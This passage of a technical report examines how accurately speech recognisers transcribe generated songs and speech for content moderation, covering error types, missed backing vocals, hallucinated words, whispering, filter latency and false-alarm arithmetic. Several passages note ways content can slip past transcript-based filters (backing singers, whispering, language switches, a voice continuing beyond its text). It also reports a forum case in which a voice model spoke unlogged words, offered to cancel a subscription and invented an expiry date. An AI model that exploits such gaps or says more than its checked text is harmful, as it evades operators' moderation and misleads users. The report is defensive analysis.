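Frangiadaki and colleagues sorted 200 errors from their best model for transcribing Greek songs. The model had been trained on singing and was given vocals separated from the accompaniment, so these are mostly errors that remain after both improvements.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding word with a different meaning | 25.5% | *krima* ("pity") became *chrima* ("money") |
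| Word boundaries in the wrong place | 24.0% | *ammoudia pote tou* became *ammou diapotetou* |
| Hallucinated or badly corrupted text | 19.5% | a line of nonsense syllables |
| Wrong spelling of the same sounds | 17.0% | a misspelling of "sirens" |
| Short function words left out or added | 12.0% | *mi* ("don't") and *de* ("not") |
| Right word with the wrong ending | 2.0% | a singular adjective became plural |

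Similar-sounding substitutions are particularly hard for a text filter to catch, because they are real words and often fit the sentence. In one example, "hand" became "old men". A person or a program has some chance of noticing nonsense syllables, because they look wrong.

The function words are a smaller group, but two of the researchers' three examples are Greek words for "not" or "don't", and losing one can reverse the meaning of a line.

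Frangiadaki and colleagues attribute many of the boundary errors to melisma, and much of the corrupted text to fast singing that blurs groups of consonants. They inferred these causes from inspecting the errors and did not vary the features of the singing one at a time. The proportions may also differ in other languages. Greek, for instance, has several spellings for the sound "i", which gives a recogniser more ways to misspell a word it has otherwise recognised.

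### Backing vocals and vocables

Removing the instruments helps much less with backing vocals than with the main voice. In MUSDB-ALT, backing vocals made up 4.90% of all the words. With the full mix, the backing words that Whisper left out amounted to 3.31% of all words, so it lost 3.31 / 4.90, or 68%, of the backing vocals. With the vocal stem the figure was 2.90%, and 2.90 / 4.90 is 59%. The same calculation for other words gives:

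| Kind of word | Share of all words | Left out of full mix | Left out of vocal stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing vocals | 4.90% | 68% | 59% |
| All words except backing vocals | 95.10% | 9% | 5% |
| Vocables | 3.27% | 54% | 46% |

A backing "ooh" counts as both a backing vocal and a vocable, so the rows overlap. Removing the instruments nearly halved the omissions outside the backing vocals, but Whisper still missed most of the backing words, which then made up more than a third of its omissions.

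Results on Jam-ALT, the four-language benchmark from Cífka and colleagues, were similar. Whisper left out about 66% of the backing words and 76% of the vocables when transcribing the full mix. The scoring program matches words in order, so in either collection it may have counted a few backing words as deleted when Whisper wrote them a line too early or too late. But Whisper inserted so few words in total that this can't explain most of the loss.

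The most likely explanation is that Whisper handles songs the way its developers wanted it to handle speech. Someone transcribing an interview in a pub doesn't want the conversation at the next table, and OpenAI tested Whisper on recordings with added pub noise. A quiet voice behind a louder one is a nuisance in that setting, but in a song it may carry part of the lyrics. Vocables pose a similar problem. Cífka and colleagues point out that people who transcribe speech often leave out "um" and "uh" to make the text more readable, whereas "la-la-la" is part of a song's rhythm and rhyme.

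Missing vocables seldom affect a filter that checks for harmful words, though a moan is also wordless and can make a song sexual. Missing backing vocals are more serious, because a user can ask the generator for backing singers who perform a line that the lead singer never sings. Based on these figures, fewer than half the words of that line would reach the text filter.

A second voice as loud as the first causes a different problem, because the recogniser can't treat it as background. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) examined speech recorded around young children, including a sample of 200 utterances for which Whisper's transcript differed from a person's. In some, two people were talking at once and Whisper failed to transcribe both. Errors were more likely when the two speakers were closer in loudness.

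In one song that Tsai and colleagues describe, their recogniser correctly transcribed "what doesn't kill you makes" but got the rest of the line completely wrong when the melody rose and a lower harmony came in. Because the high notes and the second voice arrived together, it is unclear which caused the errors. They also found frequent errors wherever singers performed overlapping verses.

Even MUSDB-ALT omits the most difficult vocals. Syed and colleagues left out six of the 45 English songs in the MUSDB18 test set. Two had long sections with three or more interacting vocal lines, which the researchers couldn't divide into lead and backing. One consisted of screaming with no intelligible words, and three were mainly instrumental, with a few heavily processed vocal samples. The exclusions were reasonable, since a WER requires a correct text to compare against. But the 23.6% and 14.2% figures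 therefore don't apply to dense choral writing or extreme metal, both of which people can request from a generator. A service would still have to decide what to do with a screamed song even if its reviewers couldn't make out the words.

### Words that nobody sang

A recogniser can also write words during an introduction or a guitar solo, when nobody is singing. Whisper's encoder converts the sound into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers and the text so far to choose the next piece of text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that the decoder has no symbol for silence. To write nothing, the decoder has to stop immediately, and it does this worse than anything else. When it doesn't stop, it writes whatever its learned word patterns make likely.

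Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 600 music clips, and the model wrote words for 97% of them. Some of the clips may contain singing, since the collection's labels don't reliably distinguish songs from instrumentals. The model also wrote words for 90% of 1,168 other sounds, a more trustworthy figure because their labels confirm that they contain no voice.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found a lower rate with the same model, which wrote words for 40% of about 301,000 clips without speech. They used different recordings and kept more of Whisper's default settings, some of which suppress output when the audio seems to contain no speech. They left out music because they couldn't tell which tracks had vocals. Both studies show that Whisper often invents text when nobody is speaking, but neither gives a rate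 for instrumental music alone.

Most of the invented text is harmless. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of it in Barański and colleagues' experiment, which also produced subtitle credits. These phrases presumably come from the captions of online videos in Whisper's training data, where they often accompany closing music or silence. But the transcripts also included an obscene threat of violence. If Whisper wrote that during the instrumental introduction to a lullaby, the text filter would probably block the song.

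The length of the gap matters more than the sound in it. Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 recordings to different lengths. Whisper hallucinated text for 12% of them at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds, the most audio it can process at once. The same sound could produce different text at different lengths. When the researchers put such sounds before or after a spoken sentence, they detected hallucinated or repeated text in 12% of recordings with 10-second sounds and 45% of those with 30-second sounds. Many songs have instrumental breaks of that length.

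Syed and colleagues' results suggest that Whisper can hallucinate words even without instruments. They counted words in runs of ten or more consecutive insertions, which inspection showed were nearly all hallucinated. In 30-second passages from the full mix, which left out long gaps in the singing and never cut through a line, these words amounted to only 0.12% of the number of words sung. When Whisper processed entire songs and chose its own cutting points, the figure was 1.09% for the full mix and 0.95% for the vocal stems, where the gaps contain no instruments.

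The researchers suspect that cutting the audio in the middle of singing triggers hallucinations. Long gaps may also cause them, since the whole songs contained such gaps and the passages did not. Barański and colleagues found that adding silence to speech produced hallucinations in 17% of recordings, compared with 21% when they added other sounds. The figures for songs are probably too low, because counting only long runs misses short hallucinations such as a stray "thank you".

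Other models have similar trouble. In *BASS*, Jang, Ahia and colleagues (2026) asked audio-language models to transcribe songs section by section, and many added so many words that their error rates were far above 100%. The researchers attributed this to the length of the songs and the amount of background sound.

Repetition can also begin with words that someone actually sang, as in the Qwen-Audio transcripts in *CMI-Bench*. According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), saying "hey" ten times can make Whisper write it hundreds of times. A decoder predicts each word partly from the text it has already produced, so each repetition can make another more likely. Songs have many places where this can start, such as choruses and chants.

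*Beyond Transcription* traced the loops to a small part of the model. Using 102 spoken recordings prone to cause them, the researchers either switched off parts of Whisper's decoder or replaced their activity with activity recorded on clean speech. The most influential part was one attention head, among many components that determine which moments of the audio the decoder uses for the next word. Intervening on that head alone reduced repetition by 78%. The test used speech, so it doesn't show whether the same head causes loops in songs.

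Some versions of Whisper loop far more than others. Zolkepli made 1,440 clips that each repeated a sound or word a known number of times. Large-v3 wrote no extra repetitions in 95% of them. But the worst 5% of transcripts from large-v3-turbo, a faster version with a much smaller decoder, had at least 18 times as many repetitions as the audio. For one version of Whisper adapted to Malay, loops in roughly 1% of clips raised the WER on recordings of Malaysian speech from 33.9% to 60.7%.

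## Is generated speech easier to check than song?

Generated speech is usually much easier to transcribe than song. The best recognisers now make at most about one error per 80 words on clear English read aloud, compared with about one per eight words on whole English songs. But a filter has far less time to check a live conversation than a song, and the text that a voice model supplies with its speech can differ from what the listener hears.

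Software can now transcribe clear speech very accurately, as two recent reports from Alibaba show. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives a word error rate (WER) of 1.19% on the easier half of LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), on the next version of the model, gives 1.23%, and lists 0.67% for a competitor, FireRedAudio. Differences this small mean little because, as the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* points out, recognisers are now so accurate on several test sets that mistakes in the reference transcripts limit their scores.

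Those recordings are of human readers, but generated speech seems about as easy. For *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), researchers turned questions from two text benchmarks into speech with GPT-4o-mini-TTS, an OpenAI speech synthesiser, and transcribed it with Whisper-medium, an older recogniser. Only two clips had a character error rate above 30%. The researchers also listened to 100 random clips and understood all of them.

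Some errors in tests like this come from the recogniser, not the synthesiser. For *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), researchers transcribed each generated clip with two recognisers and kept the lower error rate. People who listened to a sample of the clips that still had errors rated many of them highly. The researchers concluded that most mismatches were recognition mistakes or words that sound alike.

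Expressive speech is a harder test than reading questions aloud. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) tested speech generators on performing scenes with several characters. The best generators had a WER of 3.97% in English and a character error rate of 2.58% in Chinese. These figures include both the generators' and the recogniser's errors, yet they are still far below the error rates for songs.

Some voice assistants can also sing, so checking their output can mean checking songs as well as speech. *VITA-QINYU* (2026) describes a conversational model that sings on request. Transcripts of its singing had a word error rate of 21% for the smaller version and 27% for the larger, partly because the model sang the wrong words.

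### Speech that is still hard to transcribe

Recognisers are much less accurate on other kinds of speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live recognisers in October and November 2026. The table combines some of its results with Alibaba's. Each row gives the lowest and highest error rates among the recognisers tested on the same recordings.

| Kind of speech | Lowest | Highest | Tested in |
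|---|---|---|---|
| Accented English conversation | 16.1% | 28.6% | *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* |
| Mandarin in extreme noise | 16.2% | 63.2% | *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* |
| Seven Asian languages, real-world recordings | 15.1% | 41.9% | *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* |
| Mandarin meetings | 13.9% | 33.2% | *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* |
| Emirati Arabic | 48.8% | 61.8% | Mansoor and colleagues |
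| English across a room, with other people talking | 38.7% | 94.9% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Whispered English | 1.0% | 32.0% | Mansoor and colleagues |

The rows on noise and distance matter less for generated speech, because a service can check the audio file without a microphone or a room in between. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) tested five recognisers on emotional and shouted speech by actors and found that all of them got worse as the phone moved away from the actor. That result also matters less for generated speech. But a user can ask for a noisy scene, such as an argument in a crowded bar, and then the noise is part of the file.

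Speech audio can also contain overlapping voices. People in meetings interrupt and talk over each other, which helps explain why even the best recogniser got about one character in seven wrong. Generated dialogue in which the characters take turns should be easier to transcribe, as the *DRAMA-Eval* scores suggest.

For less common languages, the kind of recording matters as much as the language. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR had a WER of 25.0% on real-world Malay but 5.1% on Malay read aloud. Its WER on synthetic Malay in a clear, neutral voice is probably closer to 5.1%. Emirati Arabic is hard for every system, though some of the errors may occur because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

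A recogniser can also identify the spoken words but write them in an alphabet that the filter doesn't expect. When Mansoor and colleagues tested recognisers on 20 Urdu clips, Zoom's wrote 19 of them in Latin letters. Qwen3-ASR wrote 17 mostly in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, even though the researchers had selected Urdu. A list of banned words in Urdu script would match almost nothing in those transcripts.

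Speech recognisers can lose whole sentences when a recording switches languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in other languages and set the recognisers to English only. Gemini, Deepgram and Whisper lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of the recordings. They still lost it in 33% to 46% when the researchers selected both languages. Each recording also switched speakers, so a single voice changing language might give different results. Even so, an operator who sets the recogniser to English could miss an assistant's insult in Spanish.

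### Whispering

Whispered speech is made without vibrating the vocal cords, so it lacks much of the sound that speech recognisers are trained on. This matters for moderation because a user can ask a voice model to whisper something sexual or threatening.

Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven speech recognisers on recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and then in a whisper. On the normal readings, every recogniser had a word error rate of 2.5% or less. On the whispered readings, the error rates of five recognisers, including those from Google and ElevenLabs, rose by less than one percentage point. Zoom's rose from 0.9% to 25.0% and Qwen3-ASR's from 1.1% to 32.0%, mostly because they left words out. The passage is well known, so whispers with less predictable wording may be harder to transcribe.

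Qwen3-ASR's poor result was largely due to the speech detector run before it, a small program that decides which parts of a recording contain speech. The detector had treated many of the whispers as silence. On another set of whispered recordings, less strict detector settings reduced the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. The WER of Whisper (the recogniser) on those recordings rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when a detector discarded everything it judged to be silence. Operators have good reason to use detectors, since recognisers often hallucinate text when nobody is speaking, but a detector can also remove a whispered threat.

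Results for Mandarin vary just as widely. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recognisers had character error rates between 0.6% and 0.8% on normal speech. On whispered speech, the rate was 1.6% for Seed-ASR, 3.8% for Qwen3-ASR and 19.5% for Fun-ASR. So recognisers can transcribe whispered speech, but an operator has to test them on it separately.

### What a correct transcript leaves out

A transcript leaves out who seems to be speaking, as well as the tone of voice. "Come here, I want to show you something" reads the same whether the speaker sounds like an adult or a child, but that difference could decide whether the recording is acceptable. "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send me some money?" breaks no rule as text, but it may be part of a fraud if the voice imitates a real person.

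In 2024, OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for unauthorised voice generation, among other risks. According to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers of its newer voice models looked at child-coded voices and impersonation, as well as sexual content, self-harm and scams.

Software can recognise some of the tone and wordless sounds that a transcript leaves out, but its accuracy varies widely. One version of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR correctly identified non-speech vocal sounds in 93% of cases on one benchmark, but a speaker's emotion in only 58% on another, and that was the best emotion score of the four models compared. Emotion is not the same as a threatening or sexual delivery, but the low score suggests that judging tone of voice is much harder than recognising a sob.

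Some recognisers also leave out words by design. Many people who dictate messages don't want their hesitations and corrections in the text, so Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR has an optional "polishing" mode that removes them. Gemini's transcription service has a similar setting. If a voice says "I'll kill him, sorry, I mean call him", a polished transcript might contain only "I'll call him". Safety checks should use the word-for-word setting, because the listener still hears the words that polishing removes.

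### How long can a live filter take?

A service can generate a whole song and check all of it before anyone listens. Transcription adds little to the wait. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B needed about 0.015 seconds of computing per second of audio in its developers' speed test, so a three-minute song would take under three seconds. The service would also have time to run a second recogniser and compare the results.

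People notice much shorter delays in a conversation. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives times for a typical two-step check on what users say to a voice system. Transcribing a clip with a small version of Whisper takes 180 to 220 milliseconds, and running a text classifier on the transcript takes another 50 to 100, for a total of 230 to 320 milliseconds. GPT-4o took about a third of a second on average to begin its answer, so adding the check could nearly double the pause.

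The real delay may be longer, since those times depend on the hardware. Transcription with Ranjan and colleagues' own model took 600 to 700 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Mansoor and colleagues tested commercial services and two recognisers they ran themselves, and the final text typically arrived 313 to 760 milliseconds after the audio ended. Adding a text classifier would bring the total to between 360 and 860 milliseconds.

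Before any of this processing starts, the filter also has to collect enough speech to transcribe. Suppose it checks the reply in two-second pieces, and the voice speaks at 150 words per minute, which is five words per piece. The service then has three main options:

| Method | Extra wait before the reply starts | What the listener could hear unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back each piece until it passes | up to 2.3 seconds | nothing |
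| Check the text that the model writes before it speaks | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds | anything the voice says that isn't in the text |
| Play the sound at once and stop if a check fails | none | up to 2.3 seconds, or about six words |

Buffering, or holding back the sound, gives the most protection. The 2.3-second wait assumes that the model generates speech no faster than it plays. If it can produce two seconds of speech in half a second, the wait falls to about 0.8 seconds. Later pieces usually add no wait, because the service can check each one while the previous one is playing. But a piece may end mid-sentence. If one ends with "I'm going to kill" and the next begins with "the lights", the filter has to judge the apparent threat before it has the rest of the sentence.

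Stopping the audio mid-sentence keeps the conversation fast, but the listener may already have heard the harmful part. "I know where you live" is only five words, so the whole threat could play before the check finished. This method works better for limiting a long harmful answer, such as a set of instructions, than for preventing a short insult.

Smaller pieces would shorten the delay but give the recogniser less context. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR had a WER of 13.4% on English with a delay of 400 milliseconds, and 11.8% when it could use the whole recording. Accuracy drops much more for unusual words. Across nine specialist subjects, Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR's live text contained 64% of the technical terms that speakers used, while the final text after each utterance contained 93%. Live text may miss slurs and drug names in a similar way, since many of them are also rare in ordinary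 speech.

A direct audio classifier skips transcription. The one Ranjan and colleagues built takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card. It still has to wait for enough sound to judge, so a faster classifier removes only part of the delay.

### What OpenAI says about its live checks

Because the GPT-Live models can listen and speak at the same time, a filter can't rely on a reply having a clear end. OpenAI says it checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can redirect the response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call.

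OpenAI does not say in the card how much of a reply the listener could hear before an interruption, or whether the checks use a transcript, the model's text or the audio. It checked both transcripts and the voice for GPT-4o, but may not do the same for GPT-Live.

The card's safety tests don't measure the live filter separately. Some grade the models' responses to difficult spoken requests. In others, people tried to provoke harmful answers with the system-level protections turned off. That is a sensible way to test the model itself, but it can't show how often the filter catches a harmful answer or how quickly it stops one.

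### When the voice and the text differ

Checking the model's own text protects the listener only if the voice says what the text says.

When a synthesiser reads out a finished answer, the speech differs from the text mostly where the synthesiser misreads it, but many newer models produce text and sound together. *VITA-QINYU* describes one way to do this. The model alternates between writing a few tokens, which are words or parts of words, and producing a few short slices of sound. Each new piece depends on everything before it, so the sound normally follows the text. But the model learned this from its training examples, and the method doesn't force the two to match. The text also runs out first, and the model then finishes its reply with sound alone.

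Generating text before the speech gives a filter time to check it, but if the voice continues past the end of the text, the filter has no text to check for the extra speech. VITA-QinYu can't correct the problem later either, because its conversation history keeps only the text of its earlier answers and would not include anything else the voice said. The history leaves out the speech because it is long and mostly repeats the text.

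Researchers usually measure how much a spoken answer differs from the written one by transcribing the speech and comparing the two texts. *TELEVAL* (2025) defines consistency as 1 minus the word error rate (WER) between them. If a 100-word answer and its transcript differ by four words, the consistency is 96%. Some or all of those four differences could be the speech recogniser's mistakes. The recogniser can also hide a real difference, because it tends to replace an unclear word with one that is likely in context, which is often the word in the written answer.

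*VocalBench-zh* (2025), which compares speech sounds instead of whole words, found that Mandarin voice models most need to improve the match between their speech and text in long answers. The speech sometimes repeated phrases, left out fragments or stopped too early, and checking only the text would not detect these errors.

The voice can also say things that are missing from the transcript. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a problem with GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. A developer had set up the model through Microsoft's Azure service to help customers choose a device protection plan. In one conversation, the voice correctly listed six plans, then offered to cancel the customer's subscription and made up an expiry date. The transcript ended just after the list, with the single word "I", but the voice continued for several more seconds. The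 developer received no error message.

These cases come from one developer, who reported only two or three in about two weeks of testing and didn't say how many conversations took place, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. The cases show that the text supplied with a spoken answer can be missing exactly the part that went wrong. A service that checks the text because it's faster can reduce this risk by also transcribing the audio as it plays and stopping the voice if the two texts differ. Evaluators don't need to answer in real time, so they can save the audio and check that instead of the model's transcript.

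## When does a wrong word become a wrong moderation decision?

A transcription error changes a moderation decision only if it affects the words the decision depends on, and those words can be a tiny part of a song. Heijne (2024), in *Recommending Appropriate Lyrics to Youngsters*, counted curse words in the written lyrics of about 38,000 songs. Curse words made up a median of 0.93% of the words in pop songs and 2.44% in rap songs. These medians presumably cover only songs with at least one curse word, because about two-thirds of the pop songs had none.

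A 300-word pop song with swearing might contain three curse words. A recogniser that missed only those three would have a word error rate (WER) of 1%, far better than any system in the whole-song tests, but a filter looking for swear words would find none. A recogniser whose only errors were writing "a" for "the" thirty times would have a WER of 10%, but the filter's decision would still be correct.

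WER also adds together errors that have opposite effects. Missing words tend to let violating songs through, extra words can get acceptable songs blocked, and substitutions can do either. Mansoor and colleagues found that the mix of errors differs even between recognisers with the same WER. Compared with what people reading aloud actually said, transcripts from ElevenLabs' recogniser had 5.7 extra words per 100, and those from Gemini's had 1.6.

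### One decisive word

Suppose a song breaks the rules only because it contains a particular slur, and the filter blocks any song whose transcript includes that word. If the recogniser misses the slur with probability 0.2 and the singer uses it once, the filter fails 20% of the time. If the singer uses it three times and the misses are independent, the filter fails only when the recogniser misses all three, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

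The misses won't be independent if all three occurrences are in the same layered chorus. The same harmonies and drums cover the word each time, so a recogniser that misses it once will probably miss it again. For example, suppose one chorus in five is so dense that the recogniser misses the slur 80% of the time, while in the other four it misses only 5%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of missing all three is now:

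0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.103

That is about 10%, roughly 13 times the figure for independent misses. In the extreme case, the recogniser gets the word right in every chorus of a song or in none, so the chance is 20% and repetition doesn't help.

A miss rate of 0.2 is also too low for a word that only the backing singers use. Whisper lost 68% of backing words in full mixes. At that rate, it would miss all three occurrences of a word 31% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

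A theme that runs through the whole song is easier to catch. Suppose ten lines praise a massacre, the recogniser garbles each line with probability 0.2, and the text filter needs any four readable lines to recognise the theme. If the errors are independent, the filter fails on fewer than one such song in 1,000. Clustered errors would raise this figure too, but the filter would still fail only if the recogniser garbled at least seven of the ten lines.

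### Decisions that survive a bad transcript

Deciding whether a machine wrote a song's lyrics is a task of this kind, because the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (International Society for Music Information Retrieval conference, ISMIR, 2025), Frohmann and colleagues tested whether automatic transcripts preserve enough of that evidence, using human recordings in nine languages and songs that Suno made from lyrics written by three language models.

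Whisper large-v2 transcribed each song. A language model then turned the transcript into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and a small neural network trained on those numbers labelled the song as human or AI-generated. The researchers compared this detector with one that used the written lyrics and one that checked the sound for traces of the generator. Each score is the average of the percentage of AI songs and the percentage of human songs labelled correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

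| What the detector used | Test with Suno songs | Test with Udio songs |
|---|---|---|
| Written lyrics | 94.3% | – |
| Whisper transcript | 90.7% | 85.9% |
| The sound itself | 97.4% | 56.9% |

Using transcripts instead of written lyrics raised the error rate by only 3.6 points, from 5.7 to 9.3 mistakes per 100 songs, but that is about 60% more mistakes. The increase was less than a point for English and nearly nine points for Japanese. The network was trained on Whisper's transcripts, so it could adapt to their typical errors. Developers can train safety filters on noisy transcripts in the same way.

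The audio detector was the most accurate on Suno songs but barely better than guessing on Udio songs, which it wasn't trained on. It also dropped to 59.0% when the researchers shifted the pitch of the AI songs, while the transcript detector stayed at 89.7%. Changing the generator or pitch affects the words much less than it affects the faint traces a generator leaves in the audio.

In *Double Entendre*, Frohmann and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 generally had a slightly lower WER than large-v2 on these songs, but transcripts from large-v2 gave the best average detection score. The two versions are close in accuracy, so this shows only that a small advantage in WER may not improve detection.

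The detector may not stay useful for long. One conference reviewer of the ISMIR paper by Frohmann and colleagues argued that language models will soon write lyrics that nobody can tell from human ones. The detector's average score fell to 81.6% on lyrics from language models missing from its training data. The reviewer also argued that Suno and Udio may be too alike for Udio to count as a new kind of generator. Neither objection undermines the narrower result that a song's transcript preserves most of the evidence about its style.

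Medical screening gives similar results. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) describes a classifier that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech transcripts. It was 88% accurate on both manual transcripts and automatic ones with a WER of 33.9%, but its answers differed between the two in 8 of the 48 cases. If the accuracy was exactly the same, four answers must have become wrong and four right. The automatic transcripts also led to more false positives, so a classifier can flag more healthy people, or more acceptable songs, without any change in its overall accuracy.

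An earlier study of the same task, *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2019), added artificial errors to transcripts and found that missing words harmed classification significantly more than extra or substituted ones. If that also holds for moderation, it is a problem for songs, because missing words were Whisper's most common type of error on full mixes.

The most direct evidence about moderation comes from speech. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) examined 1,954 English and Spanish clips that came with automatic transcripts. They found mistakes in 21% of the transcripts, corrected them by hand and ran three text-based toxicity classifiers on the original and corrected transcripts.

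Correcting the transcripts improved the classifiers only slightly and made little or no difference to how often they wrongly flagged clips that mention groups such as women or Muslims. One Spanish clip in the collection describes a very bad man who killed many Jews. The annotators judged it acceptable, but a classifier that treats any mention of Jews as a warning sign could flag it even with a perfect transcript. So when transcripts are fairly clean, most of the wrong decisions come from the text classifier, and a better recogniser won't fix them.

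Song transcripts contain far more errors, so correcting them would probably help more. Bell and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat on songs, but developers of transcript-based filters don't always test how transcription errors affect the filter's decisions, even on ordinary audio. In *Forgive or Forget*, Pal, Rajanala and colleagues (2026) built a filter for audio search that transcribes each clip and removes toxic ones. They split long files and cut out silences to reduce transcription errors, but report no such test for the errors that remain.

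### Searching around key words

A text classifier that reads all the lyrics at once can miss one violent line in a long, harmless song. *SAFE* (2026) instead searches the lyrics for key words and classifies only the passages around them, sorting explicit content into categories such as sexual content, violence and substance use.

The researchers tested the method on 4,104 Spotify tracks and measured its performance with macro F1. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the songs in a category and most of the songs it puts there belong there. Macro F1 is the average across categories. Classifying passages gave a macro F1 of 0.884, compared with 0.780 for a simpler classifier that used the whole lyrics. About 6% of the individual category labels were still wrong.

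*SAFE* describes a method for lyric text and doesn't mention transcription, so the lyrics were presumably written ones, although the paper's abstract doesn't name their source. The improvement may not carry over to automatic transcripts, because the method depends on finding key words. If a recogniser transcribes "gun" as "gone", the search may skip the passage, and the classifier then never receives the rest of it, even if every other word is correct. A whole-lyrics classifier would still have those words, so it could perform better than *SAFE*'s method on poor transcripts, even though it performs worse on clean text.

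The passages might help with the opposite error. If the recogniser inserts a slur in a lullaby, the classifier could use the surrounding words to detect that it doesn't belong. Testing both effects would require running the two classifiers on written lyrics and on transcripts of the same songs.

The labels that such classifiers learn from are imperfect too. *SAFE* uses the label "Other Explicit" for songs that Spotify flags but that fit none of the researchers' own categories. Spotify relies on rights-holders for its flags and has no public definition of "explicit". *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* (2026) compared these flags with a language model's ratings. Spotify had flagged 167 (27%) of the 623 songs in which the model found sexually explicit content. Some of the 623 may be mild, since they include songs with even a little such content. Still,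 a filter trained to reproduce Spotify's flags would probably let many sexual songs through.

### False alarms from misheard and invented words

A recogniser can turn an innocent word into an offensive one that sounds similar. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar looked for such errors in transcripts of about 7,000 videos from popular YouTube channels for children in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022). In their examples, "crab" became "crap", "brave" became "rape", and "fluffy" became "fucking".

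In total, the researchers counted 813 highly inappropriate words in transcripts from Amazon's recogniser and 57 in Google's transcripts of the same videos. For the 59 videos from a channel of nursery rhymes and children's songs, the counts were 13 and 1. These are possible errors, because the researchers did not check every word against the audio, but they did publish 652 clips in which a recogniser had produced an offensive word that nobody said. Both recognisers are several years old, and current ones should make fewer such mistakes. The difference between the two still shows that an operator's choice of recogniser can greatly change the number of false alarms.

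Invented text can be worse, because it doesn't have to resemble anything in the recording. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in spring 2023. About 1.4% of the recordings produced hallucinated text, with 312 such transcripts across the two runs. After a sentence about rescuing a cat from a tree, for example, Whisper added that other people had sat down next to a woman and fondled her.

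The researchers judged that 38% of the 312 transcripts contained some kind of harm, but that includes invented names and phrases such as "thank you for watching", which a moderation filter would ignore. The 19% that contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes are more relevant to moderation. They amount to about 59 of some 26,000 transcripts, or 0.2%.

A 0.2% risk can add up over a song. The recordings averaged about ten seconds, so a three-minute song is as long as 18 of them. If each ten-second stretch independently carried the same risk, about 4% of songs would get at least one such line. This estimate is rough, because the recordings were speech and the service has since changed. When the researchers reran the 187 problem recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinated text. But songs often have long instrumental breaks, which make hallucinations more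 likely.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations when they tried the same 187 recordings on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. Other companies' systems now have it too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings without speech, and that Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%. The test didn't measure how much of that text was harmful.

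WER can't measure these errors on instrumental music. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct text is empty when nobody speaks or sings, so N in the formula is zero and the division is undefined. A recogniser could have a very low WER on songs with lyrics and still cause false alarms on instrumentals.

Choosing a recogniser that rarely invents text can make the filter miss more. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper adapted to Malay and trained partly on audio without speech. It wrote words for only 9.3% of recordings without a voice, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. An operator who switched to it would get fewer false alarms partly because the filter would have less text to check.

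### Small error rates on 90,000 songs a day

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. In early 2025 the figure was just over 10,000, according to a report that Frohmann and colleagues cite.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of these tracks breaks the rules, and that a check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. These three rates are assumptions for the sake of the example, not measurements of Deezer's tracks or of any real filter. On 90,000 tracks a day, they give:

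- 90 violating tracks, of which the check finds 72 and misses 18
- 89,910 acceptable tracks, of which it wrongly flags about 1,800

Only about one flagged track in 26 breaks the rules, so automatically removing every flagged track would remove about 25 acceptable songs for each violating one. Staff would need about 94 hours a day to listen to every flagged track in full, at three minutes each. Listening to only 15 seconds around each flagged line would take about eight hours a day, and would be enough to tell whether the transcript had invented the line.

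The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Violating tracks found | Violating tracks missed | Acceptable tracks flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 1,798 | 4% |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 81 | 9 | 1,798 | 4% |
| False positive rate of 0.2% | 72 | 18 | 180 | 29% |
| One violation in 100 tracks | 720 | 180 | 1,782 | 29% |

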